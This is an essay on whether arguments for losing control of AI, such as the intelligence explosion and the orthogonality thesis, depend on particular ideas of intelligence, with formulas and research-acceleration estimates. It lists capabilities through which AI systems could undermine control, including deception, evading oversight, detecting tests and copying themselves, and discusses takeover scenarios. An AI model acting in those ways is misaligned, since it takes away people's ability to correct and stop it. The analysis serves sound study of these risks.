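# Whether arguments for AI loss of control depend on assumptions about intelligence

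## What "loss of control" and "intelligence" mean in this debate

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or that because of these systems they can no longer steer outcomes they care about. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced it, as did the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the passage in which Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

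Good's reasoning depends on a concept of intelligence that some critics think cannot support it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed five fallacies in the talk that opens the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). One is the assumption that a chess computer's kind of intelligence is continuous with a person's. Another is that intelligence can exist in a "pure" form, apart from the limitations, biases and goals of any particular creature. Mitchell was discussing progress in AI rather than loss of control, but if warnings about loss of control depend on a mistaken idea of intelligence, refuting that idea would defeat them. Otherwise, she could be right about all five fallacies without weakening the warnings, though they could still be false for other reasons.

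### Control of a system and control of the future

A widely used definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said "no clear path to regaining control", which is vaguer because an unclear path can still turn out to be easy. Emergency planners have adopted the newer wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts incidents by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", and recovery makes sense only in the first case.

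The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, no matter how hard that ability is to recover. An AI agent that ignored its operators' stop command for an afternoon and then crashed would meet this definition but fall well short of the other, so two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether control was lost.

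Loss of control is broader than takeover, in which AI systems themselves gain decisive power over people, though many readers equate the two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the discussion has been about takeover by capable systems that are misaligned, meaning that what they act to bring about differs from what their developers or users intend. Under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can also cede control passively, without any system having worked against them. Bengio and colleagues recognise this passive kind but limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind.

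Chin and colleagues also say that writers move from losing control of an AI system to losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without explaining how one leads to the other. Either can happen without the other. A copy of a model running on rented servers where nobody can find it is out of control, but if it does little there, humanity's prospects barely change. Conversely, every AI system in an economy could obey its owner and stop when told, while their combined effects leave nobody able to steer wages, news or public policy. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. A system needs some skills to escape its operators, but it is much less clear what kind of intelligence, if any, obedient systems would need for people to lose control in the second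 way.

For the active kind, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions. Systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access and the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues then give a partial list of the capabilities:

- acting and planning autonomously
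- deception
- inferring what people believe and want
- situational awareness, which includes a system's ability to use information about itself and about whether it is undergoing a test
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- copying or adapting itself

Intelligence is not on the list. According to a note to the list, the definitions concern only observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether a system is conscious. A critic can still argue that no machine will have these capabilities to a dangerous degree without some richer kind of intelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect AI never to acquire them. In February 2026, before the incidents of that summer, Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

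### Four uses of the word "intelligence"

General intelligence is competence across most of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, including reflection on goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this sense in 2014 to define superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon read the definition to mean more of the same intelligence that humans have. They expect that such an intellect could examine and change its goals, because people can.

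Bostrom had used "intelligence" more narrowly two years earlier, to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at finding effective means to whatever goal a system has. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly wrote in 2019 that a thing is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Instrumental intelligence in this sense doesn't depend on whether the goal is good, so a route planner can excel at finding the fastest way to an address nobody should visit.

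Claims such as "AI will soon be more intelligent than we are" rely on a different idea of intelligence, as a position on a single scale that ranks all intelligent systems, at least roughly. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this assumption commensurability and count it among the commitments of researchers who hold that intelligence is one universal capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of such a scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to combine unusual insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same domain.

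Psychology offers some evidence that people's intelligence can be placed on a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman named g, for general intelligence. The same may not hold among machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that human intelligence tests assume the person taking them is not just a bundle of special routines for answering test questions. A computer might be just that, and could get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else.

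The remaining use ties intelligence to a humanlike mind, one with understanding or experience. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a usage that links intelligence to consciousness and so sharply separates sentient beings from a "merely algorithmic" intelligence that runs mechanically and experiences nothing. Bostrom, by contrast, described his definition of superintelligence as noncommittal about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Because usage varies, people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, as when a critic says it is not because it understands nothing, and an engineer says it was intelligent enough to get past a security check.

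### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt to define intelligence exactly. They collected definitions by psychologists and others, looked for what these had in common, and settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

Their model is a repeated exchange. An agent acts, and an environment replies with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. With heavily biased coins it may be better to guess none or two, and an intelligent agent would notice the bias after enough rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, test or task fits this mould. An agent's universal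 intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far and gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in reply.
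- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and so measures how well the agent does there.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
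- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the resulting score, a single number.

The formula amounts to testing the agent in every environment and adding up its scores, with simple environments counting for much more than complicated ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, while one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter apply this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is complicated enough to have a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment. Its universal intelligence is therefore very low. It would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and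 usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward.

No program can calculate $K$ for every case, so nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the formula as a definition, not as a practical test. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a more awkward problem, which is that the score depends on the reference machine used to measure complexity. Some choice of machine will make any given environment dominate the sum, so that an agent's score comes as close as one likes to its performance in that environment. On a machine that gave chess the shortest description, Deep Blue would score near the top. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine alters $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about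 a million. The ranking of agents therefore depends on a choice that the mathematics does not determine, and Mitchell's complaint about "pure" intelligence can be directed at that choice.

The formula combines three of the uses of "intelligence". The term $V$ is instrumental intelligence, or success at a given goal. The sum over $E$ adds the breadth that people associate with general intelligence, but not the ability to question a goal, since the reward comes from outside the agent. Because the output is one number, the formula puts all agents on a single scale, which is why Oldenburg and colleagues cite it as an example of commensurability. The three uses don't have to be combined. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many sorts of goal in many sorts of setting, but they deny that it is a unified capacity.

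Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the humanlike mind out of their definition of intelligence. The philosopher John Searle imagined a room that gives fluent answers in Chinese although the man inside only follows rules and understands no Chinese. Legg and Hutter respond that understanding matters to them only to the extent that it changes measurable performance. They treat consciousness the same way, and add that this does not deny that it exists.

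### Testing an argument by substitution

A reader can test whether an argument for loss of control depends on one of these ideas by writing it out as numbered premises with a conclusion. The reader can then use one sense of "intelligence" in every premise that contains the word or a related one, such as "smarter" or "superintelligent", check whether each premise is still plausible and whether the conclusion still follows, and repeat this with another sense.

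"Intelligence" must have the same sense in every premise of an argument. Otherwise the argument can look sound because each premise is true in some sense of the word, even though no single sense makes them all true. Müller and Cannon check for this using two senses, general and instrumental. They mark each occurrence of the word with a small *g* or *i* and look for mismatches between premises.

When a substitution does damage, the amount of damage varies, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

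An argument depends most seriously on an assumption when it fails without it. In many films, for example, machines rebel because they resent their treatment. An argument that predicts rebellion for this reason depends on machines being capable of experience, because without experience they could not feel resentment and would lack this motive to rebel.

In other cases, rejecting an assumption about intelligence removes only one of several defences of a premise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini ask why AI systems that sought power might succeed in getting it. One answer is that the systems will be superintelligent, which they take to mean highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power, whether or not the systems are conscious or have a unified general intelligence. One reason to expect such systems is that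 human-level AI might rapidly produce much better AI. Rejecting that forecast removes one support for this answer. But they also suggest that capable systems could become very numerous, since software is easy to copy, and that people might hand over power because the systems are useful, and a critic has to address those answers separately.

A different view of intelligence may instead leave the argument standing and change only how likely or how fast loss of control seems. That change can still matter. Suppose an argument has five premises and a reader gives each a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it. The argument then gives its conclusion a probability of about 33 per cent. If a different view of intelligence lowers just one premise to 40 per cent, the figure drops to about 16. No premise has been refuted, but a government deciding how much to spend on the problem might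 reasonably decide differently. Speed matters too, because people with thirty years to notice and correct a mistake are better placed than people with two.

An argument about a bet shows how the test works. Someone proposes to play the chess program on a phone for money, and a friend advises against it:

1. The program is more intelligent than you are.
2. When two players meet at chess, the more intelligent one usually wins.
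3. So you will probably lose your money.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the first is false, because the program can only play chess. The first premise is also false if intelligence means a humanlike mind. It is presumably false if intelligence means a position on Legg and Hutter's scale, for the same reason that Deep Blue ranks low on that scale. In all three senses the person is the more intelligent player, so the second premise implies the wrong winner and is a poor guide to games of this kind. Both premises are true only if intelligence means instrumental intelligence with winning at chess as the goal, and the conclusion then follows. A person who replies that the program does not really understand chess may well be right but will still lose the money.

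This example also contains the smaller kinds of dependence. If the friend supported the first premise with a magazine's league table of the world's smartest machines, a critic could discredit the table, but the program's record of games would still support the premise. If the program were weaker than the friend thought, the game might last longer or the odds might shorten, but the friend's advice would be the same.

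Instrumental intelligence is enough to save this argument because the bet concerns only what happens on the board. An argument about who ends up controlling an economy or a government has no such limit. Müller and Cannon ask how a chess program, which has no information about anything outside the board, could ever become a danger beyond it. So when an argument for loss of control uses the instrumental sense, it also matters how wide a range of goals and settings each premise requires the skill to cover. A premise that requires a very wide range brings back much of what people mean by general intelligence, but that alone doesn't bring back the single scale or the humanlike mind.

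## The intelligence explosion argument and the idea of a single scale

Of the main arguments for loss of control, the intelligence explosion argument assumes the most about intelligence, because it treats intelligence as a quantity that machines could keep increasing. Good described the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), before the 1965 passage that made it famous. He wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He thought the result could be utopia or extermination. He still wanted the machine built, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the published form of the 1965 argument, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

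### The argument in numbered steps

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into premises that a critic can attack one by one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

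1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be superintelligence.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each step also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought that if anything stopped the process, it would most likely be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to build the next generation.

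For premise 1, he argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. For premise 2, he argues that if machine learning produces a human-level system, a better learning algorithm or longer training should soon produce a more intelligent one.

Good's reasoning supports premise 3. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin. If this margin makes it correspondingly better at designing machines, it can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by the same margin. The successor can do the same, and enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

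All three premises compare machines with people as more or less intelligent, so they need at least a ranking. The proportionality thesis needs more, since a ranking shows which of two machines is ahead but not whether the steps between generations are shrinking. Suppose that successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some test of intelligence, doubling each time. The logarithms of those scores are 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, so on a logarithmic scale the percentage gains get smaller. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He asks only that the measure used agree well enough with our intuitive judgements. But a listener at one of his talks, writing for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++.

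Bostrom's version, from his 2014 book on superintelligence, makes the quantity explicit. As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out, the model is a single fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{D}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the intelligence of the system and $dI/dt$ is how fast it grows. $D$ is optimisation power, the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once the system does most of its own design work, $D$ rises in proportion to $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If $R$ falls as $I$ rises, intelligence grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity in a finite time.

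Bostrom expected $R$ to fall because of past progress in AI. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, he suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. If roughly constant human effort achieved that, each unit of intelligence must have required less and less effort. In the resulting model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

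An intelligence explosion would explain only how a superintelligence could arise quickly. An argument for loss of control also needs the premise that a superintelligence could take power from people.

### Strange intelligence

A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that unless intelligences fall into a linear order, whatever grows exponentially on the graph can't be intelligence.

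They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who objects to the usual picture of progress from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Schneider calls chatbots "savant systems" because they surpass people in some ways but lack abilities, such as reliable counting, that ordinary adults take for granted. To match a normal human in every ability, such a system would have to improve at some things and get worse at others, which no developer would want. So AI may never pass through a humanlike stage, and Schneider warns that anyone who waits for that stage as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

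Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using "human level" as a mark on the scale. They argue that the mark moves, since people stopped counting chess as a test of intelligence after computers mastered it. They also call it parochial, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the standard.

Their deeper complaint is about the scale itself. To place a system on it, someone would have to divide cognition into types of task, weight each type by importance, score the system on each and combine the scores. One model built this way might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally defensible as a measure of general intelligence, would give the same system a very different figure.

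In a hypothetical example, two systems take tests of coding, long-term planning and persuasion, each scored from 0 to 1. Their overall scores depend heavily on how the tests are weighted.

| | Coding | Long planning | Persuasion | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

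A software company might choose the weights that put A ahead, and a political party might choose different ones. Their choices would correctly reflect what each of them needs, but wouldn't show which system is more intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one test could reveal the underlying capacity and so avoid the need for the weights. They point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes that the models have human-level general intelligence. The same reasoning applies to sceptics who cite a ridiculous mistake as evidence that a system lacks intelligence. An image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people who fall for optical illusions.

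But the objection has a limit. A System C that scored 0.95, 0.7 and 0.8 would beat A and B on every test, so it would rank first under any weights. Bostrom defines superintelligence in nearly this way, and a definition of this kind needs no common scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system will arrive and think a lopsided one is far more likely, but that forecast could be wrong even if they are right about the scale. Their conceptual objection applies to the steps leading to superintelligence, where Chalmers's argument requires each machine to be more intelligent than the last by some definite proportion. If A designs B, there is no fact about how much more intelligent B is.

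### Ability at AI research in place of intelligence

Chalmers saw this coming and wrote a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". It replaces the word with two specific abilities. One, $G$, is self-amplifying, so that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it again. The other, $H$, is any ability we have reason to care about, such as doing science or making weapons. The argument becomes:

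1. People can build systems with more of $G$ than they have themselves, and each gain in $G$ brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems with $G$.
2. Large enough gains in $G$ bring gains in $H$.
3. So, absent defeaters, $G$ and $H$ will both rise far above human levels.

Chalmers suggests programming ability for $G$. Ability at AI research is a more natural choice now, and an example with invented numbers shows what premise 1 requires of it. If the first doubling of this ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.4, then 5.9, then 4.1, and so on. Any number of them fits within 40 months, because $12/(1-0.7)=40$. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just under 39 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, ten of them take about 26 years. The ability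 still grows a thousandfold, but progress keeps slowing, and people have decades to react.

A doubling is still an amount, so the argument may still assume a single scale. Research ability also combines several skills, such as choosing questions, writing code and finding errors, but here the outcome determines how much each skill counts. If two systems have the same staff and chips, the better researcher is the one that improves AI faster.

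Economists already measure that kind of improvement without using a concept of intelligence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing power needed to train a model to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures research capability by how far costs have fallen on a fixed panel of tasks, and calls the result a local coordinate, not a universal measure of intelligence. Someone still has to choose how much each task on the panel counts, but a poor choice could be detected because it would produce poor predictions of research progress. There is no comparable way to detect a poor choice of weights for intelligence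 in general.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view has more force against premise 2. If abilities in machines don't rise together, AI could become extraordinarily good at AI research while barely improving at persuasion or long-range planning. Chalmers treats the correlation as an open question, and thinks it more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that $G$ need only bring the ability to build other systems that have $H$. A system that was excellent at research but very bad at persuasion might still design a persuasive one.

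Cunningham and colleagues describe how the fallback could fail. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. AI research could accelerate through feedback from narrow capabilities alone, while broad ones might lag if they need data that no algorithm can replace. The researchers suspect that a narrow acceleration would cover tasks whose results are easy to verify, including mathematics and much of coding. Among the capabilities that could undermine human control, a system's ability to copy or adapt itself is close to those tasks, but persuasion is not.

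### Diminishing returns

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim about growth. An intelligence explosion requires intelligence to keep growing very fast while it increases by several orders of magnitude, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. World population had been growing at an accelerating rate in 1960, when a famous model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

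Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace only by spending far more on research, as research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

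He adds that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the rest stays the same, the whole process goes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time in any case, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

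Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He remarked that the small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many people of the time may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. This second reply is a good objection to Chalmers, but it also supports restating the argument in terms of research ability.

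The most direct answer to Thorstad is that ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates, provided that the researchers improve fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 per cent change in another. Their simplest condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

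where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the pace at which it improves, and $C$ is AI capability. The term $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ gives the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones. Thorstad's fishing pond is in this term, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors it lies well below 1. The other two elasticities multiply to give the strength of the feedback loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. To take invented values, if the pond contributes 0.5 and the loop 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If the loop contributes only 0.3, it fizzles out. Diminishing returns are present in both cases.

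Thorstad can reply that the loop may weaken, and the newer models support this. Burtsev finds that if a field has a limit and research gets steadily harder near it, self-amplifying progress must end before reaching the limit, unless a new approach moves the limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts", which stop when AI has improved every part of the process that it is good at and the other parts become bottlenecks.

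Thorstad's evidence on computing power is weaker than it looks, because whether growth appears linear or exponential depends on the units. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each decade. Thorstad calls this progress linear, but someone who measured it by the odds could call it exponential. Chalmers' remark about rescaled measures therefore applies to his critics as well.

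Loss of control also may not require growth by orders of magnitude, which is what Thorstad sets out to refute. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Chalmers likewise thought that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. Even a short period of rapid growth might be enough for systems to surpass the people supervising them.

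### Whether AI abilities rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues use it as their measure of capability, while warning that it has flaws. The index has risen by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute has multiplied by a given factor, across many orders of magnitude. This regularity makes the index useful for forecasting. A common factor would mean that a model's score on one kind of task predicts its scores on the others. The index's steady rise is weak evidence of such a factor, because a combined score can rise smoothly while the abilities it combines diverge.

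Models perform unevenly within AI research itself. Drawing on developers' documents from 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. They find these results hard to place on a common scale. Unevenness may also be harder to see now, because a model at the top of every test looks equally good at everything. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) notes that models master within months tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

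Language models' abilities could rise together because companies train the models in similar ways on similar data, much as scores on different tests rise together within the human species. Even a strong common factor would only rank these models against each other, without showing where a person belongs on the same scale. It would still support the premise that gains in research ability bring gains in other abilities, at least for models of this kind.

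### Whether AI research feeds back on itself

Models can now do much of the routine work of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

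Most of the inside evidence is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers estimated their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for one of its models. They consider the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret. Faster coding also shifts the delay to other work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

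To estimate the strength of the whole loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, using Epoch's index.
- The response of research effort to capability is the least certain. It has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

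They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it has been rising.

The calculation uses a single index of capability only to link better algorithms to faster research, so it doesn't depend on the index's units. If Epoch made each point twice as large, the required gain and the observed gain per point would both roughly double, and the product would stay the same.

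The other inputs matter more. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of the tripling, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since such changes to the inputs can easily move the threshold above or below the observed figure, the calculation can't rule an explosion in or out. Similarly, two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, that they found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and could not exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

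A more direct test gave a modest result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In total, 82 improvements, nearly all by people, had made training 33 times faster.

The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models work on the contest separately, starting from a March 2026 record and with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) fits this result. It compares AI agents to robots that help with the apple harvest but mostly pick the low-hanging fruit. A contest in which dozens of records had already been set would have few easy improvements left.

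A year of spectacular progress would not prove that AI progress had become self-amplifying. Burtsev shows that more chips, money or staff can produce rapid growth without self-amplification, and that a self-amplifying process may at first look like ordinary progress. Self-amplifying progress differs in that a gain in one generation of AI produces a larger gain in the next.

### Which version needs a single scale

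Chalmers' first version fails the substitution test if there is no single scale. Its premises compare any two systems by intelligence, and the proportionality thesis also requires the differences between them to have meaningful sizes. Bostrom's equation also requires this, since $I$ has to stand for some amount. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore raise a serious objection to both, and a defender who insists on the word "intelligence" has to say which weights are right and why.

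The intelligence explosion argument survives if it replaces the single scale with instrumental intelligence, taking better AI as the goal. It then needs a measure of research progress, which exists, and a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which nobody has yet demonstrated. It also assumes that systems good at research will have the abilities that make loss of control possible. Someone who thinks that machine intelligence is strange has good reason to consider this last premise less likely, but not to dismiss it, because a system with uneven abilities might be strong in exactly those.

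Neither version requires a humanlike mind. Chalmers defines intelligence in his argument by behaviour, so a system that understood nothing and felt nothing would count as superintelligent if its outputs were good enough.

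## The argument that any level of intelligence can go with any goal

An intelligence explosion would produce very capable systems, but capability alone would not make them harmful. A superintelligence that cared about people might leave them better off. Anyone who concludes that superintelligent AI threatens humanity therefore needs a reason to think it might not care. The best-known reason is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal.

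A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. In a well-known story, a superintelligent system with the paperclip goal turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. The system pursues a worthless goal extremely well, without malice or errors in reasoning.

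### The thesis and the argument built on it

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, the thesis implies that an agent could be at almost any point. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess computers, which differ enormously in skill but all have the same goal. They doubt that either intelligence or goals can be ordered along a single axis, but the thesis doesn't depend on this. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, the thesis can be restated as the claim that almost any bundle could go with almost any goal. The objections to a single scale therefore don't affect this argument, though they weaken Chalmers' argument for an intelligence explosion.

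The words "more or less" allow for odd exceptions, such as a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid. The thesis is only about what is possible, and does not imply that AI systems will have random goals or that harmful goals are likely.

Bostrom connected the thesis to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about good and evil without acquiring any wish to do good. But Bostrom held that the thesis does not depend on Hume's view, though it draws support from it. The forum essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes his reason, which is that the thesis would hold if any agent, however intelligent, could have built-in desires that would motivate it to pursue any course of action. The thesis might then be true even if beliefs sometimes motivate an agent, as long as strong enough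 desires could outweigh them.

The essay replies that imagining such an agent settles little, and that what matters is whether a mind vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that some things aren't worth doing. This is a fair point about what is likely, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about what is possible. Much of the later dispute depends on the same distinction.

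Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. They call this the singularity claim.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, which here means a risk of human extinction.

The singularity claim already includes loss of control. The orthogonality thesis affects only whether losing control would be a disaster. If intelligence always brought good goals, people might still lose control, but to machines that treated them well.

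### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the sense Bostrom uses to define superintelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which can serve any end. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but the thesis would then hold for only that part of the system's intelligence, and another part might reject the goal.

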